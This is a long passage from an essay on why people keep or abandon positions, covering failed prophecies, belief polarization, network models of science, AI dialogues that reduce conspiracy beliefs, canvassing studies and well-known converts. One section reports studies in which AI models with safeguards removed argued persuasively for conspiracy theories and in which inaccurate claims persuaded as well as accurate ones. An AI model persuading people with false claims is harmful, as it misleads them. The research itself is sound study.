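Kelly makes a strong case that the group recruited before the prophecy failed and that the researchers interfered, but a weaker one that belief ended afterwards. Martin told a UFO magazine in 1955 that she hadn't really expected a saucer to pick her up physically, which sounds as much like a reinterpretation as a retraction. Kelly found no record that Laughead or his wife Lillian formally recanted. The Debrief's *Alarm Bells Went Off* quotes the historian Aaron Gulyas, who points out that all three became more committed to UFOs after the prophecy failed.

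Kelly and Gulyas can both be right, because they are referring to different beliefs. Martin and the Laugheads dropped the failed prediction but kept the outlook behind it, much as a campaigner might quietly drop a forecast. Later researchers who studied other groups after failed prophecies mostly found that conviction or recruitment declined. The book is now poor evidence that people become more zealous when they are proved wrong.

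The theory of cognitive dissonance never depended on this one case, but one of its standard experiments has also failed to replicate fully. In 2024 Vaidis and colleagues repeated it in 39 laboratories, asking students to write an essay against their own view. The students' views shifted towards what they had written, but it made no difference whether the experimenters had stressed that the students were free to refuse. The theory predicts that it should.

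### How two reasonable people can move in opposite directions

If Ana and Ben, from the earlier example of Bayesian updating, agree on how strong a study is, they must both shift their beliefs in the same direction. Alan Jern, Kai-min Chang and Charles Kemp showed in *Belief polarization is not always irrational* (2014) that this need not be true when a third factor affects what the evidence means.

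Suppose a company announces that its own tests found a technology safe. Chloe and Dan each think there is a 50% chance that the technology is dangerous. They also agree on how likely the announcement would be in each of four situations.

| | If the technology is dangerous | If it is safe |
|---|---|---|
| The company is honest | 20% | 90% |
| The company publicises tests mainly when it has something to hide | 80% | 30% |

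Chloe and Dan read the same announcement and follow the same rule, but they disagree about whether the company is honest. Chloe is 90% sure that it is. Weighting the two rows by that figure, she thinks the announcement had a 26% chance of appearing if the technology is dangerous and an 84% chance if it is safe, so her credence in danger falls from 50% to 24%. Dan thinks there is only a 10% chance that the company is honest. His figures are 74% and 36%, so his credence in danger rises from 50% to 67%.

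Further tests by the same company would drive them further apart. Their crux, the question whose answer would change their view of the larger dispute, is whether the company is honest. They would do better to investigate that or find a tester they both trust.

Jern and colleagues applied this kind of analysis to several earlier studies, including the one on the death penalty. They also ran a new experiment in which people tended to move in the directions the analysis called for. An observer therefore can't infer bad reasoning just from seeing two sides move apart, though this doesn't show that the death penalty students reasoned well. In Dan's case, much depends on whether he has good reason to distrust the company.

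### The ulcer case

A second argument for staying is that a field can benefit when some people keep working on a view that the evidence so far doesn't favour. Doctors once thought that stress and excess acid caused most stomach ulcers. Some researchers had suspected bacteria since the nineteenth century, but most of the field lost interest after 1954, when the American doctor E. D. Palmer examined stomach samples from more than a thousand patients and found no bacteria. His staining method showed the bacterium poorly. In the 1980s Barry Marshall and Robin Warren showed that a bacterium causes most ulcers, for which they won a Nobel Prize in 2005.

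The philosopher Kevin Zollman uses this history in *The Epistemic Benefit of Transient Diversity* (2010) to illustrate a computer model. In a hypothetical example, a group of doctors has two treatments, one that works 50% of the time and one that works 49.9% of the time.

1. Each doctor starts with a random opinion of how well each treatment works.
2. Each uses whichever treatment he or she currently thinks better, on 1,000 patients, say.
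3. Each sees the results of the colleagues he or she is connected to, and updates on those and on his or her own.
4. They repeat this until opinions settle.

The risk comes from the second step, because nobody tests a treatment they think is worse. With 1,000 patients, luck commonly shifts a success rate by a percentage point or two, far more than the real difference of a tenth of a point, so the better treatment can easily have a bad first run. If every doctor sees every result, they may all abandon it at once, and then nobody collects the data that would correct the mistake. If the doctors are arranged in a ring and see only their neighbours' results, the bad results spread more slowly. Some doctors carry on with the better treatment, and their later results can persuade the others to return to it. Zollman found that the ring took longer to settle but more often settled on the right answer.

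Stubbornness can have the same effect. When Zollman gave the doctors stronger starting opinions, which took more data to change, well-connected groups also did well because someone always kept testing. Groups of stubborn doctors with few connections did badly because their disagreements lasted too long. On this view, a scientist who sticks with an unpopular idea may help the field even if the idea is probably wrong.

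Rosenstock, Bruner and O'Connor (2017), however, found in *In Epistemic Networks, Is Less Really More?* that poor communication helps only when the problem is hard, with nearly equal options, small studies and few researchers. The ulcer case was also chosen with hindsight, and most ideas that scientists abandon never come back. *Theory‐Refuting Findings in Psychology* (2025) adds that philosophers who defend holding on to a theory after contrary results have given too little thought to whether the scientist could be working on something better.

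### When mistrust makes the split permanent

Cailin O'Connor and James Weatherall changed one feature of this kind of model in *Scientific Polarization* (2018). In their version, scientists give less weight to a colleague's results the more the colleague's opinion differs from their own. If this mistrust is strong enough, they ignore anyone whose opinion differs by more than a certain amount.

The group can then split for good. Scientists who favour the new treatment keep testing it and become surer that it works. The sceptics use the old treatment, so they produce no evidence about the new one, and they ignore those who do. More trials by the believers would not change the sceptics' minds. The stronger the mistrust, the more scientists ended up with the wrong view.

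Mistrust of this kind is a cruder version of Dan's, and it can seem just as sensible to the person who feels it. By contrast, the stubborn doctors in Zollman's model still count every result they see, whoever produced it, but change their minds slowly. Together, the two models suggest that persistence helps a field as long as the people who persist keep testing and listening to their critics. Neither model is a measurement of real scientists, but Martin's campaigners, who met their opponents only to debate them, look more like the agents in O'Connor and Weatherall's model.

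### Telling reasonable persistence from entrenchment

A person who is staying for good reasons should be able to say in advance what would change their mind. The answer has to be something that could happen soon enough to matter. "A ten-year study finding more hip fractures in fluoridated towns" qualifies, but "real evidence" doesn't. Others can then check whether the person changes their view when the result arrives. Even a small change counts. Ana's credence rose from 0.1% to 1%, and she was right to keep her position.

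How someone responds to a failed prediction is also informative. The philosopher Imre Lakatos thought scientists could justifiably protect a central idea by changing a secondary assumption, as long as the change led to new predictions and some of them came true. Martin's message about the light explained why there had been no flood, but nobody could test that explanation.

It also helps to compare how a person treats welcome and unwelcome studies that use the same method. Someone who cites a small survey in support of their view and then dismisses a larger one as too small is probably judging studies by their results.

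People occasionally admit that they hold a position because of what they have given up for it. When Riecken asked Laughead for help with his supposed doubts, Laughead replied that he had burned every bridge and said, "I can't afford to doubt." His sacrifices gave him a reason to not want to be wrong, but they had no bearing on whether a flood was coming.

All of these signs concern how a person holds a position, and an entrenched campaigner can still be right. A campaigner's silence about what would change their mind is weaker evidence than a scientist's, because opponents would seize on any such admission. But someone who names a test in public has made a commitment, and if Deutsch and Gerard's result carries over, they should find it harder to back out when the test goes against them.

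## What kinds of evidence and conversation move people who already hold a view?

People may also keep a position because nobody has answered their own reasons for holding it. Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2024), in *Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI*, tested this on believers in conspiracy theories, whom many psychologists considered almost immune to evidence. The experiments went as follows:

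1. The participant described a conspiracy theory he or she found convincing and gave reasons for believing it.
2. An AI model condensed this into one statement, and the participant rated from 0 to 100 how sure he or she was that it was true.
3. The participant exchanged three rounds of messages with GPT-4 Turbo, an OpenAI model that the researchers had told to argue against the theory by answering those reasons. A control group discussed something unrelated.
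4. The participant rated the statement again.

Across two experiments with 2,044 believers, the conversations cut belief by about 20% on average, so a typical person who started at 80 would end at about 64. The effect was still there two months later and appeared even among people with deeply entrenched beliefs.

In 2026 the journal Science, which had published the paper, warned readers about errors in the public dataset and inconsistent screening of participants. According to Phelan's *Editorial Expression of Concern on 2024 Research Article*, the researchers reported that a corrected analysis gave results of the same direction and size. Costello and colleagues released corrected data that September, which is the source of the figures above. The finding also has support beyond this dataset. Brendan Nyhan, whose 2010 experiment made the backfire effect famous, says that he and his students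 reproduced the result in two experiments, according to Retraction Watch's *Science flags paper that found AI chatbots help debunk conspiracy theories*.

### What made the AI conversations work?

The AI might have persuaded people by being friendly, by seeming neutral or by wearing them down. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested these explanations on 1,290 Americans by changing one feature of the conversation at a time. Their average starting score was about 82 out of 100.

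| What was different about the conversation | Average fall in belief, in points |
|---|---|
| Nothing (the standard version) | 10.9 |
| The researchers told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| The AI gave answers half as long | 13.8 |
| The researchers presented the exchange as a debate | 11.9 |
| The researchers warned people that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
| The AI tried to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument | 3.8 |

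Only the last change made a clear difference. Without facts, the AI used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and it was about a third as persuasive. Each variation had only about 130 people, so the experiment could easily have missed differences of less than six points. Admitting that you want to change someone's mind may therefore make you slightly less persuasive, but it doesn't ruin the attempt.

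A second experiment, with 903 people, tested whether a conversation was necessary. The full conversation lowered belief by 14.6 points, a single message answering the person's reasons lowered it by 11.8, and a chat about something unrelated lowered it by 1.4. After the full conversation, 23% of those who had thought the theory probably true (above 50) thought it probably false (below 50). Conversation seems to matter more for political opinions. *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (2025) reports that on British political issues an AI was 41% to 52% more persuasive in conversation than in a single message.

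*Dialogues with Large Language Models reduce conspiracy beliefs* (Boissin, Costello and colleagues, 2025) found in an experiment with 955 people that the model's arguments worked about as well when participants thought they were talking to a human expert, so people weren't just deferring to a machine. A person who knew enough could presumably persuade people just as well, but few people know a relevant fact about every theory a stranger might bring up.

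### False facts persuade too

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) compared how well AI models and skilled human persuaders could change British adults' views on policy in text chats. Debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition moved people by 8.3 points out of 100, and the AI models moved them 4.6 points further. The AI's advantage came mostly from how much it wrote. When the researchers limited it to messages of human length at human speed, it only tied with debaters who had practised against it.

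The more checkable claims a persuader made, the more persuasive they were, and inaccurate claims worked about as well as accurate ones. Many of the human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, shared values or open questions than on facts, but they did no better than the rest.

An AI can also use this method to argue for a conspiracy theory. For *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) recruited people who were unsure about a theory and had an AI argue for or against it. In the first experiment, with 1,092 people and a model whose safeguards the researchers had removed, belief rose by 13.6 points when the AI argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 when it argued against it. But more people moved by 40 points or more when the AI argued against the theory (16%) than when it argued for it (7%).

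In a later experiment, the researchers told the AI to use only accurate arguments. It then raised belief in the theories by only 4.6 points but still lowered it by 11. Nearly all the theories were false, so the rule favoured the side with better evidence. Without the rule, the AI was about equally persuasive in both directions. A person who changes position after a conversation full of facts may therefore have been persuaded by a well-prepared advocate without moving closer to the truth.

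### Where the effect shrinks or fades

Evidence-based persuasion works less well when there is little evidence to cite. Costello, Rabb and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models*, ran experiments within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump (472 people) and the 2025 assassination of the activist Charlie Kirk (1,042 people). Chatting with an AI about the conspiracy theories lowered belief in them by about 7 points more than an unrelated chat did. After the Trump shooting, when the public knew almost nothing about the gunman's motives, the AI relied more on urging caution and asking questions.

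Even beliefs connected to people's identity seem open to change. The ADL, an American organisation that campaigns against antisemitism, supported an experiment with 1,224 people who believed an antisemitic conspiracy theory. Conversations with an AI substantially reduced their belief.

How long the effects last varies a great deal. In the original conspiracy experiment, the effect faded little over two months. *The Levers of Political Persuasion* reports that only 36% to 42% of the effect on British political issues was left after one month. When Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 of their participants rate their views again after five to ten months, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. Effects on political views may fade faster because people keep hearing new arguments about immigration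 or taxes, while someone who learns why a photograph of the moon landing looks odd may never need to think about it again.

Other studies found similar limits. *AI Tutors vs. Tenacious Myths* (2025) found that an AI conversation worked better than a textbook-style correction, but the gap had narrowed by the two-month follow-up. Both still worked better than no correction. *Dialogues with AI Reduce Beliefs in Misinformation* (2025) reports that the conversations corrected particular beliefs but did not lastingly improve people's ability to spot falsehoods on their own.

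### Doorstep conversations

Some campaigners use a method called deep canvassing, in which the canvasser asks about the voter's own experience, listens without judging and tells a personal story. *Durably reducing transphobia* (Broockman and Kalla, 2016) describes a test in Miami, where 56 canvassers spoke with 501 voters for about ten minutes each. Some voters talked about transgender people and recalled a time when they themselves had been judged for being different, while the rest talked about recycling. The first group was less prejudiced than the second for at least three months, and the difference was larger than the fall in Americans' average prejudice against gay people between 1998 and 2012.

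The study attracted unusual attention because in 2015 *Science* had retracted an earlier paper on such conversations, by Michael LaCour and Donald Green. PBS reported that LaCour denied the claims against him but said he couldn't prove his case because the original data no longer existed.

*Reducing Exclusionary Attitudes through Interpersonal Conversation* (Kalla and Broockman, 2020) then tested which part of the method mattered, using three experiments with 230 canvassers and 6,869 voters. In the first, on unauthorised immigrants, canvassers who only gave arguments had no measurable effect. Those who also exchanged stories without judging reduced hostility for at least four months. The effect was 0.08 standard deviations, according to PoliSciData, enough to move a person from 50th to about 53rd in a line of 100. The other two experiments, on attitudes to transgender people, found effects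 of 0.08 and 0.04. These effects are small but may be worthwhile for a campaign that talks to thousands of people.

Kalla and Broockman tested different kinds of story separately in *Which Narrative Strategies Durably Reduce Prejudice?* (2023). Their evidence favoured hearing about the experience of someone in the other group. Asking voters about their own lives may therefore matter less than the Miami study suggested.

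Part of the reason arguments failed on the doorstep but worked so well on a screen may be that a canvasser can't produce dozens of relevant facts on the spot. The beliefs were also different. Facts can disprove a claim that the moon landing was a hoax, but dislike of a group of people needn't rest on any particular claim. Entrenched technical disputes involve both kinds of belief. Whether fluoride weakens bones is a question for evidence, while a campaigner's conviction that the other side doesn't care about poor families is closer to the dislike the canvassers encountered.

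### Judging an attempt too soon

In *The Affective Tipping Point* (2010), Redlawsk, Civettini and Emmerson studied how much bad news it takes to turn people against a politician they like. They analysed 189 people in Iowa who spent 25 minutes reading about four invented primary candidates. After about seven minutes, each person said which candidate they preferred. From then on, a computer made some of the new information clash with the person's views, so a supporter of abortion rights might read that their preferred candidate opposed abortion rights. The chance of a clash was 0%, 10%, 20%, 40% or 80% for each item, depending on the group.

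Only people in the 40% and 80% groups lowered their rating of the favourite. Redlawsk and colleagues then fitted a curve relating support to the share of unwelcome information each person had actually read, some of which came from ordinary disagreements with the candidate. Support rose slightly until about 13% of the information was unwelcome, then began to fall. Above about 28%, support was lower than it would have been with no unwelcome information.

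There is stronger evidence that a lot of bad news weakens people's views than that a little hardens them. The three groups that saw the least bad news did not differ reliably from each other, so a little may have had no effect. The curve also compares different people, so it doesn't show that any one person moved from hardening to doubt. Those who saw a lot of bad news started lowering their ratings straight away.

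Even so, the experiment suggests that it is a mistake to give up after one argument. Someone who doesn't change their mind after a little contrary evidence, or who becomes more committed to their view, might still respond to more of it. The exact percentages have little bearing on real disputes, because the participants had preferred their candidate for only a few minutes and had never defended the choice to anyone, whereas someone who has campaigned for twenty years would presumably need far more contrary evidence.

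Early success can also be misleading. Hackenburg and colleagues' debaters would have looked effective on the day, but less than a year later their effect had almost disappeared.

### When a safety message hardens opponents

In 2019 Naomi Mandel of Arizona State University and Nguyen Pham published a study of how people react to messages about GM food. They ran three online surveys with about 900 people in total, according to ASU News, and sorted them by how strongly they supported or opposed GM food. Participants read that independent researchers and international agencies had found GM food as safe as conventionally bred food.

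After a message about safety, weak opponents of GM food became more accepting of it, but strong opponents became less accepting and were willing to pay more for food without GM ingredients. Strong opponents responded better to an infographic about nutrition, price and shelf life. Mandel's explanation is that any mention of safety reminds them of danger, while a message about benefits doesn't.

This may not be an exception to Wood and Porter's finding that corrections rarely backfire, because Mandel and Pham measured acceptance of the food. A person can believe a correction without coming to like the thing it defends, much as Trump's supporters accepted fact-checks without liking him less. The safety message also came from official bodies, which strong opponents may distrust, as Dan distrusted the company's tests. It was a general assurance and, unlike the AI conversations, didn't answer anyone's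 particular worry.

The benefits message is also limited because it doesn't address whether GM food is dangerous. It may persuade people to buy the food, but someone who has told the public for years that GM crops are unsafe has little reason to retract that claim just because GM tomatoes keep longer.

### Would any of this work on a campaigner?

Nearly all the participants in these experiments were members of the public who answered in private and had no organisation or reputation to protect. Few studies have tested experts who had something to lose, and even McDiarmid's psychologists probably had little at stake.

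Some results suggest that commitment is less of an obstacle than it appears. In *Just the Facts*, people who called their theory very or extremely important to their worldview still lowered their belief in it by 8 points on average. Those whose friends and family largely shared the theory lowered theirs by about 7 points more than a control group did. But participants could change their minds without their friends knowing, so neither result shows what happens when changing your mind means losing those friends.

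Campaigners have also heard the other side's arguments many times. *Just the Facts* found that previous exposure made no clear difference, but people who thought the arguments they had heard were weak moved less. Most leading partisans think this of their opponents' arguments and have spent years explaining why. Repeating a familiar argument is unlikely to move them much, but an argument or result they haven't yet had to answer has a better chance.

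How far a conversation moves someone also depends on the state of the evidence. An AI arguing against the claim that the moon landing was faked can use decades of good refutations. No comparable refutations exist for a dispute that has lasted because the evidence is mixed or because the sides disagree about who has the burden of proof. For such disputes, the drop of about 7 points in the days after the two shootings is probably a better guide than the 15-point drop, and even 7 points could be too high for an expert.

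The advice to find out a person's actual reasons and answer them with specific evidence should carry over to technical disputes, since the psychologists McDiarmid studied also shifted their views when they saw relevant results. Deep canvassing might make members of rival factions less hostile to each other, but it is less clear that it would change anyone's estimate of a technical risk. Framing a conversation as a debate did no harm in private chats with an AI, but that probably doesn't carry over to public debates, because they have an audience.

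Successful persuasion would also be hard to see. In the second *Just the Facts* experiment, average belief fell from about 80 to 66 after the full conversation. A campaigner whose belief fell that much would still be on the same side, with no change of position to announce.

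## What do the converts of past technology controversies have in common?

A few campaigners have publicly changed sides, and some have described in print how it happened. Five well-known cases come from the disputes over fluoridation, climate change, nuclear power and GM crops. Mark Lynas and the American physicist Richard Muller moved towards the view of most experts, while John Colquhoun and the three General Electric engineers moved away from it. The British environmental writer George Monbiot, who came out in favour of nuclear power, is harder to place. No single field of experts can settle whether to build nuclear plants, because the decision depends on costs and alternatives as well as safety.

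### Two scientists who checked the figures

Colquhoun was once a fierce supporter of fluoridation. In *Why I Changed My Mind About Water Fluoridation* (1997), he recalls pouring scorn on a fellow Auckland councillor who opposed it, and persuading the majority to fluoridate the city's water. He later became Auckland's Principal Dental Officer and published a paper crediting fluoridation with a fall in children's tooth decay.

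In 1980 Colquhoun's superiors sent him on a world tour to prepare him to lead a national campaign. Before he left, they confided that decay seemed to be falling just as much in places without fluoridated water, but they expected fuller figures to show a benefit. Researchers he met abroad had noticed the same pattern and told him they also expected fuller figures to show a benefit. Colquhoun writes that he came home "reinforced in my pro-fluoridation beliefs", although in Martin's short account the tour changed his mind.

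He began to change his mind when he looked at new records covering almost every child in Auckland. Children in the unfluoridated part had needed fewer fillings than those in the fluoridated part. He asked for the national figures, which came with a warning not to make them public, and most districts showed a similar pattern. At first he agreed with his colleagues that fluoride toothpaste must explain it. But few children in unfluoridated Auckland used the toothpaste, and older records showed that five-year-olds' teeth had begun to improve before anyone used fluoride.

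He then found that 25% of children in fluoridated Auckland had the mottled teeth that fluoride can cause, and around 3% of all the children had a more severe form. By 1983 he believed that fluoridation did more harm than good. In January 1984 he wrote to the regional authority that fluoride might also have harmed the bones of some of these children, and his dental colleagues responded with derision.

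The American public health dentist Horowitz (2001), who had debated Colquhoun in Brazil in 1988, argues that treatment records cannot support such conclusions. Many dentists had decided what needed filling without a common standard, and around that time the profession was becoming more willing to leave early decay untreated. People in unfluoridated towns also ate and drank products made with fluoridated water, which would hide some of the benefit. These are serious objections, but the one about standards applies equally to Colquhoun's earlier paper in favour of fluoridation, which relied on the same kind of records, and his colleagues had accepted those records then.

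Muller, a professor at Berkeley, also changed his mind over data he had helped to assemble. Muller (2012), in *The Conversion of a Climate-Change Skeptic*, an article for the New York Times, began "Call me a converted skeptic." He and his daughter Elizabeth had founded a project, Berkeley Earth, to test the sceptics' objections to the temperature record:

- Cities warm as they grow, which might distort the readings, so the team repeated the analysis with rural stations alone.
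- Earlier groups had used less than a fifth of the available stations and might have picked those that showed warming, so the team used nearly all of them.
- Many stations were of poor quality, so the team analysed good and poor ones separately.
- Researchers might have introduced bias when they adjusted the data by hand, so the team automated the process.

None of these problems had unduly affected the result. The land had warmed by about 1.5°F (0.8°C) in 50 years and 2.5°F (1.4°C) in 250. The team then compared the shape of the rise with possible causes and found that it matched the carbon dioxide record far better than it matched solar activity. Muller concluded that humans were "almost entirely the cause". He said the results shocked him, according to Democracy Now!'s *Climate Skeptic, Koch-Funded Scientist Richard Muller Admits Global Warming Real* (2012).

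Muller's statements conflict on how sceptical he had been. In *Medieval Global Warming*, Muller (2003) predicted that carbon dioxide from fossil fuels would prove to be the greatest pollutant in human history. In *Global Warming Bombshell*, Muller (2004) attacked the "hockey stick", a famous graph of temperatures over the past thousand years, but added that he was concerned about global warming. He wrote in the New York Times that in 2009 he had seen problems that threw doubt on whether global warming existed. Yet in a 2009 interview, a clip of which Democracy Now! played to him, he put the warming so far at about one degree Fahrenheit.

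In the spring of 2011 a radio interviewer asked Muller whether he was a climate change sceptic. He replied, "I don't think so. I'm just a scientist" (quoted in Curry (2011), *Scientists Often Pigeonholed by Political Debates*). By 2017 he was telling Physics Today "I was a skeptic" (Appell (2017), *Richard Muller on Moving From AGW Skeptic to Believer*). He clearly changed his mind about how much of the warming people had caused. In 2011 he called that an open question, and in 2012 he answered "almost entirely". This is a large shift on an important point, but a smaller one than his phrase "total turnaround" suggests.

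### Two nuclear accidents

A fire at the Browns Ferry nuclear plant in Alabama in March 1975 shook Gregory Minor, who had designed safety and control systems for General Electric and "thought we had built in overkill". He, Richard Hubbard and Dale Bridenbaugh had spent most of their working lives building and promoting nuclear plants. They decided to leave in December 1975, according to Time's *The San Jose Three*, and resigned on 2 February 1976 to campaign for a ballot measure that would restrict new reactors in California.

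Minor (1976) told his manager in his resignation letter that nobody could prevent major accidents or sabotage, and that nuclear waste would endanger thousands of generations. He also recalled his early days at Hanford, a nuclear site in Washington state, and his wife's shock at finding a container for the family's urine samples on the doorstep. He wondered whether the "police-state atmosphere" there had been an omen. He had worked in the industry for years with that memory, but he described it as a possible warning only when he left.

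The three men already belonged to another community, the Creative Initiative Foundation, a Californian organisation that taught reverence for life. Time reported that Bridenbaugh admitted its classes might have "sensitized" them to the dangers of nuclear plants. A fellow member, James Burch, led a group campaigning for the ballot measure and helped them time their announcement for maximum effect. Within weeks they were due to testify before Congress, Nader wrote in *Sen. Pastore's Dramatic Finale*.

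General Electric insisted that Bridenbaugh and the others had never told management of "any broad concern" about nuclear power. But according to *In Memoriam*, an obituary by an allied group, the Committee to Bridge the Gap, Bridenbaugh had tried and failed to get the company and the regulator to deal with a safety problem. Both accounts could be true if he had complained about one design and not about nuclear power in general. The design was the Mark 1 containment, the structure meant to hold in radioactive material during an accident. Bridenbaugh thought its designers had overlooked the forces that a sudden loss of cooling water would create, which might tear the containment apart.

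Five of the six reactors at Fukushima in Japan were Mark 1s. After an earthquake and tsunami struck the plant on 11 March 2011, reporters went back to Bridenbaugh. ABC News' *Mark 1 Nuclear Reactor Design Caused GE Scientist To Quit In Protest* (2011) reported that he still considered the design slightly more prone than others to losing containment. Monbiot drew the opposite lesson from the accident. About two weeks later, The Sunday Times' *After Japan, this green guru's gone pro-nuclear* reported that he had declared in the Guardian, "I am no longer nuclear-neutral. I now support the technology." He argued that the plant had been through one of the harshest possible tests and that, as far as anyone knew, nobody had received a lethal dose of radiation.

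Monbiot had therefore moved from neutrality to support, not straight from opposition. A satirical column from the time, *Asinus Muses*, dates his conversion to a couple of years before the accident. He also attached conditions to his support, including more open inspection, clearer costs and a plan for old waste before anyone built new plants. He ranked nuclear power below renewable energy but above any fossil fuel, partly because burning coal also releases radioactive material.

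Other environmentalists had made the same move, including Lynas and Stephen Tindale, a former director of Greenpeace, who said that changing his mind was "like a religious conversion". Monbiot still angered his allies. One commenter put him on "the list of green traitors". Jeremy Leggett, who had founded a solar power business, feared that support for nuclear power would draw money and political backing away from renewables. From the left, Direct Action's *George Monbiot and nuclear power* said that his main argument "didn't rise even to the level of childishness".

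A nuclear accident is evidence both about how often accidents happen and about how much harm they do. Someone who had expected a meltdown to kill thousands within days had reason to become less afraid after Fukushima, while someone who had thought a meltdown almost impossible had reason to become more afraid. A poll commissioned by Friends of the Earth suggests that the second reaction was more common in Britain, where support for new plants fell from 47% to 35%. Monbiot reached his judgment before any cancers would have had time to appear, so he had to rely on estimates of the doses people had received, and he acknowledged that something "very big and unexpected" could still happen.

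### A standard from another dispute

Lynas's change began with a clash between two of his campaigns. He had opposed GM crops since the 1990s because, as he put it in his Oxford speech, a big American corporation was putting something experimental into people's food. Then he started writing books about climate change. His degree was in politics and modern history, so he had to learn to read scientific papers. He recalls lecturing climate sceptics about peer review and the importance of scientific consensus.

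In 2008 Mark Lynas was still attacking GM crops in the Guardian, and he doubts he had read a single peer-reviewed paper on biotechnology by then. A critical commenter asked whether, if he opposed GM crops because big corporations sold them, he also opposed the wheel because car companies sold it. The question stayed with him and made him see that his argument would rule out far too much, although it contained no new facts about GM crops. When he read the research, he found that insect-resistant cotton and maize needed less insecticide, and that farmers in India and Brazil had wanted GM seed enough to plant pirated versions.

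Before the Oxford speech, Lynas had already, by his own account, thrown out "all the environmentalist orthodoxy" in his third book on the environment, *The God Species* (2011), but his apology at a farming conference drew far more attention. Researchers later used the speech in an experiment on persuasion. The anthropologist John Hawks called the new stance "transparently opportunistic", arguing that Lynas had found books more profitable than campaigning. Discover's *The Knotty Biotech Issue* quotes Hawks but argues that this is unfair, since Lynas had written two books before he changed his mind.

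### The cases side by side

| | Earlier position | First doubt | Trigger | From doubt to announcement | New allies | Losses |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Colquhoun | Promoted fluoridation as a councillor and official | Figures his superiors mentioned, 1980 | Auckland's dental records | 3 to 4 years | Researchers critical of fluoride | Respect of dental colleagues |
| Muller | Criticised climate research but was worried about warming | Preliminary results, early 2011 | Close match between temperature and carbon dioxide | Just over a year | Politicians who wanted action on climate | Approval of climate sceptics |
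| Bridenbaugh, Hubbard and Minor | Built and promoted nuclear plants | Containment problem (Bridenbaugh); long-standing unease about radiation (Minor) | For Minor, the Browns Ferry fire | 11 months after the fire | Campaigners for the ballot measure | Jobs and careers in the industry |
| Monbiot | Neutral on nuclear power by 2011 | Unclear, perhaps around 2009 | Fukushima | About 2 weeks after the accident | Other pro-nuclear environmentalists | Goodwill of many fellow greens |
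| Lynas | Campaigned against GM crops | Readers' comments, 2008 | Reading the research | About 3 years to the book, over 4 to the speech | Supporters of GM crops | Trust of former allies |

Few of the converts say their opponents persuaded them. Colquhoun studied his own district's records, Muller set up his own project and Lynas did his own reading, while Bridenbaugh came across the containment problem at work. A commenter did unsettle Lynas, but with a question about his reasoning. People have less reason to distrust evidence they gathered themselves than Dan had to distrust the company's safety tests.

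The converts also describe themselves as loyal to something they had always believed in. Lynas judged GM crops by the standards he already demanded of climate sceptics. Muller said he had done a scientist's duty to be "properly skeptical", and Monbiot compared the damage from nuclear power with the damage from coal. This loyalty may have helped cause their conversions, because people give up less by changing sides if they can keep a deeper commitment. But converts would want to describe themselves this way even if it hadn't.

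Most of them had some security outside their old position. Muller had a professorship, Lynas had readers who knew him for his work on climate, and the engineers had friends who shared their worries. Colquhoun, a public servant under instructions to promote fluoridation, seems to have had the least, but Horowitz dates Colquhoun's outspoken opposition to the years after he retired, when he had less to lose. None of them had an official procedure for reconsidering, like the one biologists set up in the 1970s for research on recombinant DNA (DNA combined from different organisms).

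The converts differed in how much of their earlier position they gave up. Colquhoun went from supporting fluoridation on every count to opposing it on every count, which fits Martin's observation that leading partisans take the same side on all the issues. He later edited *Fluoride*, a journal with a long record of publishing criticism of fluoridation. Muller accepted that the climate was warming but still denied that warming had caused Hurricane Katrina or was killing polar bears. Climate sceptics had praised his project before it produced results, according to Legal Planet's *A Friendly Note to Richard Muller* (2011). After Muller's article appeared, the physicist Strassler observed in *Humans, Carbon Dioxide and Climate* (2012) that critics were attacking Muller "on all conceivable grounds". Muller told Democracy Now! that neither Republicans nor Democrats really liked his message.

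### Ebaugh's four stages

The best-known account of how people leave a role comes from the American sociologist Helen Rose Fuchs Ebaugh, a former nun. For her book *Becoming an Ex* (1988), she interviewed 185 people who had left roles that mattered to them, among them nuns, doctors and spouses. She described four stages:

1. First doubts: the person begins to question a role they had taken for granted.
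2. Weighing alternatives: they consider what else they could be, and may try it out.
3. Turning point: an event or decision makes them leave and gives them a reason they can offer others.
4. Becoming an "ex": they build a new identity that includes having held the old role.

The engineers fit this pattern best, probably because they actually left a role. Their doubts grew while they were still employed, and they spent time among people who saw nuclear power differently. They made a firm decision to leave, then worked for years as critics known as the "GE Three".

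Colquhoun fits the beginning and end of the pattern, since he had doubts and later presented himself as a "former advocate" in the opening heading of his essay. But the alternatives he weighed were explanations for the figures, such as toothpaste and better diets, and he names no single turning point between 1980 and 1983. Lynas's best candidate for a turning point, the question about the wheel, came near the start and set off his doubts. He also remained an environmental writer throughout.

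Monbiot shares little with the other converts beyond having a turning point. He remained an environmentalist and spoke of criticism from "within the movements I feel I belong to". Muller is the oddest fit, because he identified as an ex-sceptic a year after denying that he was a sceptic.

Ebaugh's stages therefore describe leaving a job or a community better than changing a belief. People can revise a belief without deciding who to become next, and may do so before they notice. The stages may also be tidier than the experience was, because Ebaugh's subjects, like these converts, were looking back. Most people have passing doubts about their work or marriage and tend to forget them if they stay, but people who leave remember those doubts as the first stage of leaving.

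### What conversion stories leave out

Accounts of why someone changed sides can become less accurate over time, and Colquhoun published his essay about fourteen years after he changed his mind. In 1976 the three engineers gave several reasons for resigning, including nuclear weapons and waste, and Time complained that they had no new arguments. By 2011 ABC News was reporting that all three had resigned because of the Mark 1 design, which Minor's letter doesn't mention. Bridenbaugh may have cared about the design most, but people now attribute his reasons to all three, perhaps because Fukushima had made those reasons newsworthy.

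These five are also famous partly because their reversals make good stories. *A Rebuttal to Mark Lynas's GMO Reversal*, an article republished by the campaign group GMWatch, says that ideological U-turns attract the media "like moths to a flame". According to Resurgence's *Renewable Revolution*, Monbiot's announcement became the most widely read article of his career. People who changed their minds slowly or undramatically are missing from the sample.

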